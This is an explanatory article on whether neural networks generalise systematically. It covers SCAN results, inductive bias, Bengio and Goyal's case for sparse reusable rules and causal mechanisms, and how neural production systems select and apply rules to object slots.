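# Sparse, modular rules and systematic generalisation in neural networks

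## What systematic generalisation is and how it is tested

A system shows systematic generalisation when it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly because it has learned the parts and the ways they combine. For example, someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately carry out "dax twice". A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Neural networks usually do well on new examples from the same source as the training data, but they are less reliable when the new examples differ from the old in some regular way, even where a person would find the new case obvious.

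Yoshua Bengio, Anirudh Goyal, Nan Rosemary Ke and their co-authors, a group centred on the Montreal institute Mila, have proposed that networks would be better at systematic generalisation if they stored knowledge as a few objects and a set of small, reusable rules. The proposal is hard to judge, partly because researchers use the label "out-of-distribution" for tests that have little in common.

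### SCAN, a test in language

The best-known test of this kind in language is SCAN, an artificial language that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Its grammar allows 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the correct answer to each command is a sequence of actions from a set of six. "Jump left" means a left turn, then a jump. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three steps. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They varied which commands they held back.

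When a random fifth of the commands was held back from training, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Accuracy stayed high until coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible combinations the training data contains, was very low. It was still about 93% with 4% of the commands in training, but about 54% with 2%. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best result was 20.8%. Forcing the network to produce an answer of the right length raised this to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explains only part of the failure.

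The test closest to the "dax" example was harder still. The networks were trained on "jump" only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every combination. On combinations such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the left-turn action also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the training data included examples of it in context. The jump action occurred only in the one-word command. The network's vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Adding 32 different composed "jump" commands to the training set raised accuracy to 88.4%, which looks more like gradual learning from examples than the sudden acquisition of a rule.

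*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap between 99.8% on SCAN's random split and 1.2% on its "jump" split using a distinction Robert Hadley drew in 1994. Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of words when each word is in a position it occupied in training. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions they never occupied in training. The random split probably requires only weak systematicity, while the "jump" split requires something close to strong systematicity.

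SCAN is an old benchmark that specialised systems have nearly solved. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% for a model trained on randomly generated grammars, not on SCAN. In the same study, transformers, the architecture behind current language models, still failed on longer outputs and new templates when trained directly on SCAN. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as outputs grew longer, under every training method it compared. A high score is weaker evidence that a network generalises systematically than a low score is that it doesn't. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, and a network may pass by using unsystematic modelling tricks.

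### Coloured balls and four kinds of test

A video of coloured balls moving on a table gives a visual example. Each ball is an entity, meaning an object or other unit in a scene that has its own state. A ball's state consists of its position, velocity, radius and colour. Most of the time a ball travels in a straight line. When two balls collide, both velocities change by an amount that depends on the balls' masses and velocities but not on their colours. All the motion in the video follows from two rules, one for the free motion of a single ball and one for a collision between two.

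A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment, often given an action. Feeding each prediction back in as input produces a rollout, which is a prediction of several future steps. For example, the model in *Learning Visual Predictive Models of Physics for Playing Billiards* (2015) predicted the balls' velocities, used them to draw the next image, and took that image as its next input.

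An out-of-distribution test uses cases that the process generating the training data would never, or almost never, produce. Four such tests are common with the balls.

| Test | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairing | Red balls hit green ones; in training they hit only blue ones | The network has tied the collision rule to particular colours |
| More objects | Eight balls, after training on at most four | Crowded scenes produce totals and pile-ups absent from training |
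| Longer rollout | Fifty predicted steps, after training on ten | Small errors accumulate |
| Out-of-range value | Balls faster or larger than any in training | The learned function is wrong outside the range it was fitted to |

The unseen pairing is a case of recombination, since every part is familiar and only the combination is new. It also comes in Hadley's two grades. A purple ball that has only ever rolled alone and now hits another ball is the visual counterpart of "jump twice". More objects, longer rollouts and out-of-range values are forms of extrapolation, in which some quantity falls outside the range seen in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same distinction for language, with separate tests for recombining known parts and for handling sequences longer than any in training.

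Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models to predict properties such as shape, size and colour from images. When one property fell outside its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside that range, while their predictions of the other properties stayed fairly accurate. Such a model would track a very fast red ball as a red ball moving at ordinary speed, but it might still pass every test of unseen colour pairings.

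Results differ again when the number of objects changes. The billiards model worked with more balls than it had trained on, and the version that processed the scene ball by ball handled the extra balls much better than the version that processed the whole frame. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on pictures of two to seven objects. One of these models usually succeeded when asked for one, eight or nine objects, but when asked for none, it almost always failed and drew one to three.

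Long rollouts add a difficulty that depends more on precision than on rules, because errors compound. Suppose each step adds a new error e and enlarges the existing error by a fraction k. After n steps the total error is e × ((1 + k)ⁿ − 1) / k. If k is 0.1, the total is about 16e after ten steps and about 1,160e after fifty. Collisions enlarge errors in this way, since a slight shift in the point of contact changes the angle at which the balls separate. A model can therefore fail a long rollout even if its rules are very nearly right, and it can pass one without a proper collision rule if the balls seldom collide.

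### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Training data alone cannot determine what a network does in any of these tests. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* A learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess which other strings are valid. One learner proposes "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, and another proposes "3,4 -> 3" because it shares more characters with the original. Both guesses fit the evidence. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

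Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every kind of data and that any generalisation requires some preference among functions. This preference may come from the architecture, the training objective or the optimisation method, and the designer may not have intended it. Convolution is a deliberate example that applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a pattern learned in one corner can be detected in the others.

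The problem remains even when the learner already knows which objects are present and how they relate. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, proved that for any model of how a scene's objects affect one another, a second model exists that matches it on every arrangement of objects in the training data but differs on an unseen arrangement. Their example is a car that usually brakes when a traffic signal shows "walk" to pedestrians. In one model the car responds if any of its signals shows "walk"; in the other it responds if an odd number of them do. While each car has at most one signal, the two models are indistinguishable. If a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the chance of braking is 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. Similarly, videos in which balls touch only in pairs don't determine what happens when three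 touch at once.

This also happens in practice between copies of a single network. The counting experiment used three training runs with different random seeds. One run failed when asked for one, eight or nine objects but correctly left the picture empty when asked for none, the reverse of the behaviour described above.

A well-chosen bias can close such a gap. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the arithmetic of motion into a video model for simulated balls. The network learns only how acceleration changes, and fixed formulas turn acceleration into velocity and velocity into position, so a ball at constant speed needs no learned correction, however fast it is going. For such balls, the position error was 0.044 inside the training range and 0.046 outside it, compared with 0.081 and 0.705 for a standard video model. The gain came from assumptions about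 motion and a compact, coordinate-like description of each frame. The model has no separate rules to choose between, so its success is not evidence for using such rules.

Inductive bias and training data can partly substitute for each other. Goyal and Bengio repeat a description of built-in structure as "training data in disguise", and they expect even a good bias to help less when the dataset is very large.

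### Symbols, rules and the dispute of 1988

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked the bias that matters most for thought. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and they held that a theory of the mind must explain why the two abilities always come together. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as a relation with three places, filled by three separate symbols, so it can represent the second by rearranging them. A network may represent the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill or the relation separately, in which case nothing ensures that it can represent the second. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out, they did allow that networks might implement a symbolic mind.

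Paul Smolensky, one of their chief opponents, accepted that networks are not automatically systematic and proposed a way to make them so. His method combines a vector for a role, such as the person introduced, with a vector for whoever fills it. This gives the network something like the separate places in a symbolic formula.

Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks can generalise systematically. In 2023 Lake and Baroni argued that a standard transformer met the challenge after training on many small artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that model on 100 new queries, each under every assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. The rules it was trained on had outputs two to eight items long, and it could not learn to output an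 item nine times, or just once. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, take a more favourable view of neural networks. They point out that large language models combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in training, that people also depart from strict rules, and that the gap between people and networks is "smaller than ever before".

The two sides are partly applying different standards. Goodale and Mascarenhas want an account of why a system must be systematic, while Griffiths and colleagues compare its behaviour with that of people. The 2023 model's failures on new queries count against it by either standard, although nobody gave the same queries to human subjects. Those failures provide little evidence about much larger models with broader training.

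Symbolic AI already had a format for rules called the production system, which researchers in the 1980s used to model activities such as mathematical problem solving. A production system has a working memory, which lists the current facts, and a set of condition-action rules. It compares each rule's condition with the contents of memory, picks a rule that matches, carries out its action, which usually changes the memory, and starts again. A rule for the balls might be "if x and y are touching, change their velocities as the collision law requires." The letters are placeholders. Assigning particular entities to them, such as the red ball to x and the green ball to y, is called binding, and it lets one rule apply to every pair of balls. A programmer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the rest. Classical production systems did not handle perception and required images to be turned into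 symbols beforehand.

### Slots, attention, graph networks and experts

In *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the production system so that a network learns the rules from video. A rule in such a network is a reusable function that updates the state of an entity, and the network also learns when to apply it. In work on synthetic data, "rule" can also mean one of the true operations that generated the data. Their design and related ones draw on four standard components, which can be chosen separately. For example, a network can represent objects and still let all of them interact, or it can have several rules and no explicit objects.

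A slot is a vector meant to hold the state of one entity, though nothing guarantees that it will hold exactly one. An encoder turns each frame into a fixed number of slots, ideally one per ball. Slots are interchangeable, so the network applies what it has learned about balls in the same way whether the red ball is in slot 1 or slot 4.

Query-key attention looks up information by similarity. The part of the network receiving information produces a query vector, and each candidate source has a key vector. Multiplying the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Ordinary "soft" attention blends the sources in those proportions, while "hard" attention uses only one source.

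A graph neural network treats entities as points and their possible interactions as links. One shared function computes a message along each link, and each entity updates its state from the messages it receives. Because the function is shared, the network can run on any number of entities. In the standard form used for scenes, interaction is dense, meaning that every entity is updated using every other, so four balls exchange 12 messages per step and eight balls exchange 56. An architecture can be sparser in two ways. Under contextual sparsity, each entity's update uses only a few other entities. Under application sparsity, the network updates only some entities at each step and skips, for example, a stationary ball.

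A mixture of experts divides the computation among several sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores them for each input. In the sparse version, only the one or two highest-scoring experts run. Each expert is a module, a part of a network with its own parameters that can switch on or off separately. A network with no built-in division into modules is monolithic. Specialisation is the degree to which each module handles one true rule and no other. Designers hope for high specialisation, with one expert handling free motion and another handling collisions, but training does not ensure it. If an expert does slightly better early on, the router sends it more inputs, so it learns more and then receives even more inputs. This can lead to collapse, in which some modules go unused while others cover several rules.

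## The case for few entities and sparse, reusable rules

Goyal and Bengio argue that larger and more varied datasets and more computing power are "important but insufficient" unless neural networks also gain new inductive biases. They look for these biases in how people handle unfamiliar situations. A driver on the usual route home can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and think on reaching a road block. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they call the fast, habitual kind of processing system 1 and the slow, deliberate kind system 2. They think neural networks are already fairly good at system 1 tasks. System 2 handles only a few ideas at a time, yet it lets people recombine old knowledge to meet new circumstances. Goyal and Bengio take this as a clue that the world, described in the right terms, has a structure that reasoning about a few ideas at a time can exploit,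 and they want designers to build an assumption of that structure into neural networks.

### Variables that people can name

The idea first appeared in *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017), a short theoretical paper. A prior is an assumption that a learner makes before seeing the data. By "consciousness" Bengio meant only the ability to attend to information and report it in words. In the proposed network, an encoder turns the agent's observations into a very large internal state. An attention mechanism then selects a few elements of that state, and the network uses only those to make a prediction or choose an action. Bengio's example is a pile of blocks about to topple. It is often easy to predict whether the blocks will land on the table, even though nobody can predict every pixel of the fall.

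The restriction is meant to improve the encoder. If each prediction can use only a few elements, the encoder does best when each element carries a lot of information, like the velocity of a ball rather than the brightness of one pixel. Bengio expected such elements to resemble the concepts people have words for, because a sentence also relates only a few concepts and can still be very likely to be true. Goyal and Bengio later called this perhaps the most influential bias on their list. They also hypothesised that nameable variables are often causes or effects, since many words refer to agents, the objects they control, and actions.

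Accurate prediction cannot be the only goal when a network learns what to attend to, because the network would pick variables that are trivially easy to predict, such as the position of a table that never moves. Bengio called the choice of a better objective an open question in both the 2017 version and the December 2019 revision.

### A sparse factor graph

The 2017 version did not say in mathematical terms what the world would have to be like for the design to work. Bengio supplied this in the revision, using a factor graph. A factor graph is a way of writing a joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take, as a product:

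P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … × fₘ(Sₘ) / Z

Each S is a subset of the variables. Each factor f is a function that gives a higher number to values that go together better. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Any joint distribution can be written in this form, because a single factor could involve every variable. The assumption is that the graph is sparse, meaning that each factor involves very few variables, although one variable may appear in many factors.

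Bengio also assumed that most factors are strong, meaning that some of a factor's variables can be predicted confidently from the others. Goyal and Bengio give the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which relates very few variables but makes a strong prediction. They point out that pixels don't allow such predictions, since the values of three pixels seldom determine a fourth. Whether the assumption holds can therefore depend on how a scene is described.

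Much of the earlier research on learned representations made the stronger assumption that high-level variables are statistically independent. Bengio objected that "knife" and "fork" are not independent, and that people combine them in statements precisely because they go together. As evidence, Goyal and Bengio cite image generators whose top-level variables are independent by construction. Those variables generally don't correspond to a word or short phrase, but many units in slightly lower layers do. Didolkar and colleagues, who built the neural production system, only conjectured that sparse dependence is the better assumption for visual reasoning.

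### Schemas, and a count of what they save

Goyal and Bengio want factors to be generic, because a factor about John, such as "if John is hungry, he looks for food", is of no use when Mary is hungry. A generic version would be "for any X, if X is human and hungry, then X looks for food, with some probability". They call such a reusable factor a schema. The network applies a schema by binding X to a particular instance, much as a production system binds the placeholders in its rules. The network stores each schema once and constructs only the part of the factor graph required at the moment.

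Suppose a scene contains six objects, each in one of ten states. The scene has 10⁶ = 1,000,000 joint states, and a table of what happens next needs an entry for each. Now suppose that objects affect one another only in pairs and that the effects add up. Six objects make 15 pairs, and a table for one pair has 10 × 10 = 100 entries, so separate tables for all the pairs need 1,500. If every pair obeys the same rule, a single table of 100 entries is enough.

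| What the learner stores | Entries, six objects | Average observations per entry after 1,000 scenes | Entries, seven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome for every joint state | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 |
| A separate table for each pair | 1,500 | 10 | 2,100 |
| One table shared by all pairs | 100 | 150 | 100 |

Each scene shows one joint state but 15 pairs. After 1,000 scenes, a learner with the full table has seen at most one in a thousand joint states and has to guess the rest, while a learner with the shared table has 15,000 observations for its 100 entries. A seventh object forms six new pairs, which adds 600 blank entries for a learner with a separate table for each pair and none for a learner with the shared table. The case for schemas is clearest here because the same reduction in entries would help with both unseen combinations and larger numbers of objects.

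The count measures how compactly someone who already knows the solution could write it down. Training may not find that compact solution, because many others fit the same 1,000 scenes. The count also doesn't show that outcomes depend only on pairs of objects. If they depend on three objects at a time, a shared table needs 1,000 entries, and a learner restricted to pairs will make errors however much data it has.

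The count of 100 is not evidence for sparse interaction over dense interaction, or for several rules over one. The saving comes from using few arguments and sharing the rule, and a standard graph neural network already does both, even though it applies its function to every pair at every step. A single table can hold the outcomes for touching pairs and for pairs that are far apart. Splitting it into two rules saves no entries and adds the step of choosing between them.

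### Independent mechanisms and local change

The argument for keeping rules separate comes from research on causality, where a mechanism is the process by which some variables determine another. Goyal and Bengio adopt the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others, and that changing one does not change the others.

In their example, altitude affects average temperature, but not the reverse. A set of weather records fits two descriptions equally well. The first consists of P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude), where the bar means "given", and the second consists of P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature). If the weather service closes its mountain stations, only P(altitude) changes in the first description, because altitude still affects temperature in the same way. In the second description, both parts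 change.

Goyal and Bengio infer from this that most changes an agent meets are local. An action happens at one place and time, so it directly affects only a few high-level variables, and its other effects follow from those. Locking a door in a maze changes one fact, although the best route may then be completely different. They support this by noting that people can often explain what has changed in a single sentence. In the example of the coloured balls, covering the table with felt changes how a ball rolls but hardly affects how two balls collide, so a network with a module for each would need to retrain only the rolling module. A network that uses one function for both might also learn the new rolling motion, but retraining could damage what it had learned about collisions.

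In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to an agent that learns a world model. The agent's actions are interventions, or changes imposed on the environment from outside, so the agent can learn what causes what by learning to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Ke and colleagues argue that the model should represent each object with a separate vector and predict state changes with separate, directed mechanisms. Direction matters in their block-pushing environment because a heavy block can push a light one but not the reverse. They class the transition part of a standard graph network as monolithic because it considers all possible pairs of objects and is not divided into modules.

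The modular models generally did better than the graph network, but this is not evidence for contextual sparsity, because they also used information about all the other objects to represent each one. In a second environment, objects change colour according to a causal graph that the experimenter chooses. Even a sparse graph can have widespread effects. In a chain of n objects, each object directly affects only the next, yet an action on the kth object can change all n − k objects after it. Whether a world looks sparse therefore depends partly on how much happens between one observation and the next.

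### Does the correct structure adapt faster?

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested the claim about local change in about the simplest possible case, with two variables, A and B, where A caused B. Each variable had ten values. They illustrated the relationship with rain and open umbrellas. They compared a causal model, which stored P(A) and P(B | A), with an anticausal model, which stored P(B) and P(A | B). With plenty of training data, the two models described the original distribution equally well.

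The researchers then changed P(A), as if the climate had become wetter, and kept P(B | A) the same. Both models adapted to the new data one example at a time. Across 10,000 runs (100 starting distributions with 100 changes to each), the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models performed equally well.

Bengio and colleagues explained the gap by counting parameters. A distribution over N values has N − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to one. When P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn only P(A), which has 9 parameters if N is 10. The anticausal model has to relearn both P(B) and P(A | B), which together have N² − 1 = 99. If P(B | A) changes instead, the causal model has to relearn 90 parameters and the anticausal model 99, and they expected a smaller advantage. They also proved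 that the average training signal is zero for any part of the causal model that was correct beforehand and whose true mechanism has not changed.

They then used speed of adaptation to discover causal direction. A learner started by assigning equal probability to the two directions and, after each change of distribution, shifted probability towards the direction whose model had adapted better. Within 500 changes it had settled on the correct direction.

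A year later, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) found a gap in the explanation. The models adapted by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps. The known guarantees on its speed typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. The original result still holds when measured by distance. When an intervention changes the cause, the squared distance is at least K times larger for the anticausal model than for the causal model, where K is the number of values each variable can take.

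The results differ when the intervention is on the effect, for example if people start opening umbrellas at random, whatever the weather. With K at 20, the causal model still has slightly fewer parameters to change, 380 against 399. But when Le Priol and colleagues simulated this case with starting distributions drawn as in the 2019 experiment, the anticausal model adapted faster. Its lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after interventions on the cause, so the causal model stayed ahead on an even mixture of the two kinds of intervention. With a second way of drawing the distributions, the causal model had only a slight advantage when the cause changed, and neither model was consistently faster when the effect changed. The model with the correct causal structure therefore often adapts faster, but not always, and the size of its lead depends on the kind of change and the starting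 distributions.

Two variables are very few, but Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, used 10 and 20, which they gave to the models directly. Each model contained one small network per variable, trained to predict that variable from others. The models differed in which other variables each network could use: all of them, only the direct causes of its variable, only the direct effects, or both.

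Models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than models that used every input, but those restricted to causes were only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to have come from using few inputs, and only a little from the right causal direction. Direction mattered more before any adaptation, when models that used only effects made worse predictions than those that used causes. Models that used both had the best average score, but they could fail badly after an intervention on an effect. For example, if people are made to open umbrellas at random, a model that relies on umbrellas to predict rain will get the weather wrong. The correct structure helped most when there was little training data and the causal graph was sparse, and its advantage shrank as the graph became denser.

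This is reasonably good evidence for sparse inputs when the variables are known and the true graph is sparse, but it has little bearing on the rest of the proposal. Scherrer and colleagues gave every model, including those they call monolithic, a separate network for each variable, so they did not compare modular networks with undivided ones. They also did not test reusable rules, because no two variables shared a network.

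### From short sentences to a sparse world

The inference from short sentences to sparse relations in the world is the weakest part of the argument. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is true only if nobody catches the ball, no string holds it, and it contains no helium. Speakers leave these conditions out because listeners already know them. Sentences may also be short because memory and patience are limited, whether or not relations in the world are sparse. Goyal and Bengio suggest that evolution may have kept working memory small because the relations between high-level concepts really are sparse. Both accounts predict short sentences, so the length of sentences isn't evidence for one over the other.

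The claim is also limited in precision and scope. Bengio describes the joint distribution as a very rough approximation that agents construct to help them plan and reason. In the abstract of his 2019 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he says only that a sparse factor graph can "approximately" capture many high-level dependencies. Goyal and Bengio limit the assumption to knowledge that people can put into words and leave everything else, including most of perception, to system 1. They remark that people can name position and velocity but struggle to explain how they expect moving things to behave.

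By that standard, video of colliding balls is an odd place to look for system 2 knowledge. The case for sparse rules there rests on physics, since balls affect one another only on contact. In the solar system, by contrast, every planet attracts every other planet all the time. One shared rule for pairs describes this very well, but a model that let each planet respond to only one other would leave out real forces.

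Sparsity is of little use to a learner with the wrong variables. Bengio and colleagues did not expect it to hold for raw observations, and they showed why with a simple rotation. Suppose a learner observes two mixtures of A and B instead of A and B themselves. When the rotation is 45 degrees, each mixture contains equal amounts of both, so a change to A alone alters both mixtures, and neither causal direction has an advantage. The researchers trained an encoder that undid the mixing, but it had to learn only one number, the angle of rotation, which is far easier than finding the balls in a video.

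Choosing variables freely creates the opposite problem, because it makes sparsity too easy to obtain. The tilt of a pair of scales holding six weights depends on all six. But if running totals count as variables, each step involves only three quantities (the old total, one weight and the new total). Similarly, a computer chip carries out enormous calculations using components with two inputs each. The claim that the world is sparse is therefore empty without some limit on what counts as a variable. Goyal and Bengio offer limits, such as being nameable and remaining stable when circumstances change. They also observe that people invent new words when the existing ones cannot explain a change, and a theorist could likewise invent new variables whenever a sparse description failed. This makes the sparsity assumption hard to refute in general, but it is easier to test in a particular network,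 where the designer has to commit to a set of variables in advance.

The proof that unchanged mechanisms receive no training signal on average applies to directed causal graphs, but Goyal and Bengio prefer factor graphs, partly because several rules may bear on the same variable and partly because some quantities, such as voltage and current, can each affect the other. In a factor graph, the constant Z depends on every factor, so after one factor changes, training will generally adjust the others as well, at least at first. The proof therefore does not automatically support local change in the schemas that Goyal and Bengio want networks to learn.

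### Limits that the authors accept

Goyal and Bengio treat biases as a partial substitute for data, so they expect the benefit to shrink as data accumulates. They suspect that a bias towards recombining parts could be worth exponentially more data when it suits the problem, but they accept that biases can be imperfect and that this shows most on large datasets. They recommend testing biases where a learner has only a few examples from a new distribution. The meta-transfer experiment is such a test, and the gap between its two models closed as examples accumulated, which fits their expectation. Success in such tests is much weaker evidence that a bias will help a network with abundant and varied data.

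Goyal and Bengio's opening claim that scale is insufficient is a judgement about where progress will come from. They do not support it with an experiment that increases data and computing power until improvement stops. Their conclusion lists scaling up as another way to narrow the gap with human cognition, alongside better optimisation and better ways of representing uncertainty.

They also say that, for the most part, nobody yet knew how to implement these biases efficiently and combine them in a single system. Didolkar and colleagues make the related point that the form of production rules determines only how a network represents knowledge. The knowledge itself has to come from training. A network that starts from video must learn to find the entities, choose a rule and bind the rule to the right entities, and a mistake in any one of these makes the others harder to learn.

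## How a network selects rules and applies them to objects

In a neural production system, an existing slot encoder finds the entities. Didolkar and colleagues designed the next part, which picks a rule, binds it to one or two slots and changes one of those slots. The sequential version changes one slot at a time, while the parallel version can change all the slots at once.

### The parts of a rule

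The network has M slots and N rules. Each rule has an embedding, a vector Rᵢ that acts as a template for the situations in which the rule applies, and a small network, MLPᵢ, that computes what the rule does. Training adjusts both, along with the rest of the system, to reduce the error in the final output. The designer chooses N, but nobody writes the rules or labels the data with them.

Applying a rule changes a single slot, which Didolkar and colleagues call the primary slot. The rule also reads a contextual slot, usually a different one, without changing it. A collision between two balls therefore takes two applications, one for each ball. In their illustration, one rule covers collisions between balls and another covers collisions between a ball and a wall, which has its own slot.

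### The algorithm in its two versions

At each time step, the sequential version works as follows.

1. The encoder computes the slots V₁ to Vₘ from the current frame and the slots' previous states.
2. The network turns each slot into a query, qⱼ = VⱼWq, and each rule embedding into a key, kᵢ = RᵢWk, where Wq and Wk are learned matrices. It multiplies every query with every key and adds a random number γ to each result. The pair (j, i) with the largest qⱼ · kᵢ + γ supplies both the primary slot, P, and the rule, r.
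3. The network compares a query from the primary slot with a key from each slot, adds noise again, and takes the slot with the highest total as the contextual slot, C.
4. The network joins P and C end to end, feeds them to the rule's small network and adds the output to the primary slot: P ← P + MLPᵣ(P, C).

It then repeats steps 2 to 4 on the changed slots until it has completed K stages, where the designer sets K.

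In the parallel version, slots do not compete. For each slot separately, the network picks a rule and then a contextual slot, and applies the rule as before. The parallel version also has a null rule, which leaves a slot unchanged. In Didolkar and colleagues' detailed algorithm, the network first decides whether a slot takes the null rule, then chooses among the ordinary rules for the slots that don't.

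Both versions have contextual sparsity, because each update reads at most one other slot. The sequential version also guarantees application sparsity when K is smaller than the number of slots, because its K stages can change at most K slots. The parallel version allows application sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. If a network with two ordinary rules and a null rule selected each one for a third of the slots, it would still change two-thirds of them at every step.

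Didolkar and colleagues expect application sparsity to help when an object is stationary or moves unaffected by the others. But a ball rolling at constant speed still changes position, so the null rule suits it only if another part of the network, such as the encoder, updates its position.

### How the network learns from a hard choice

Selecting only the highest-scoring rule makes training difficult. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. A tiny change in a score almost never changes which rule is selected, so the gradient does not indicate whether another rule would have been better.

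Didolkar and colleagues' solution is the straight-through Gumbel softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) described in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The computer draws the noise γ from the Gumbel distribution by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u). Nine draws in ten fall between about −1.1 and 3.0. With this noise, each option wins with exactly the probability that softmax assigns it from the original scores. For example, if two rules score 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the network applies the lower-scoring rule about one time in eight. The gap between the scores would have to be 4.6 for the higher-scoring rule to win 99% of the time.

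"Straight-through" refers to how the network learns from the choice. It uses only the winning rule to make a prediction, but calculates how to adjust the scores as if it had blended all the rules with weights softmax((score + γ) / τ). The temperature τ controls how even those weights are. Because the blend changes smoothly with the scores, training can raise or lower the score of a rule that lost.

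These adjustments are only approximately right. Wang and Bui (2026) explain in *Beyond ReinMax* that the exact gradient requires the error for every option the network could have chosen. In a sequential system with three slots and two rules, a single stage has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible outcomes, and three stages have 18³ = 5,832. The straight-through method needs only the error for the outcome that occurred, but its adjustments are biased, meaning they are wrong even on average.

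Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the adjustments more erratic. If two rules' scores, including noise, differ by 2, the slope that training uses is about 0.10 at a temperature of 1 and almost zero at a temperature of 0.1. If the scores are tied, the slopes are 0.25 and 2.5. At a low temperature, training therefore gets almost no signal from most choices and a very strong one from near-ties. Didolkar and colleagues set the temperature to 1.

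Making hard choices during training can also reduce accuracy. Jang and colleagues trained image generators that each made 20 ten-way choices. The error (lower is better) was 101.5 when training blended the options and 107.8 when it made hard choices with the straight-through method, although both generators made hard choices when tested. The gap was much smaller on a second task, filling in the lower half of a handwritten digit, where the errors were 59.0 and 59.7. However, blending would be unsuitable for a production system because every rule would contribute to every update.

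A losing rule's score can change, but its small network learns nothing from that stage because it contributed nothing to the prediction. This can lead to collapse, as in a mixture of experts. The noise sometimes lets a low-scoring rule win and improve, but less often as the gaps between scores widen. The network can still avoid collapse. On a simple task with four known operations, it learned a separate rule for each.

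### One time step by hand

Suppose three balls of equal mass are on a straight track. Red is moving right at a velocity of 2 and has just reached green, which is at rest. Blue is some distance away, moving right at a velocity of 1. When balls of equal mass collide head-on without losing energy, they exchange velocities, so red should stop, green should move off at 2 and blue should continue at 1. The network has two rules, one for collisions and one for free motion, and K is 3. The scores and noise values below are invented.

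| Slot | Collision rule (score + noise) | Free-motion rule (score + noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.1 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Green | 2.6 + 0.9 = 3.5 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Blue | 0.2 + 0.0 = 0.2 | 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 |

The highest total is 3.5, so green becomes the primary slot and the network applies the collision rule to it. Without the noise, the network would have chosen red. With these scores, it chooses red and the collision rule 43% of the time, green and the collision rule 29%, and blue and the free-motion rule 19%. The other 9% of the time, it applies an unsuitable rule.

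Next the network selects a contextual slot for green. Suppose the totals are 2.8 for red, 0.6 for green itself and 0.1 for blue, so it selects red. If the network has learned the correct collision rule for equal masses, the rule outputs the contextual ball's velocity minus the primary ball's, which is 2 − 0 = 2. Adding this to green's slot gives green the correct velocity of 2.

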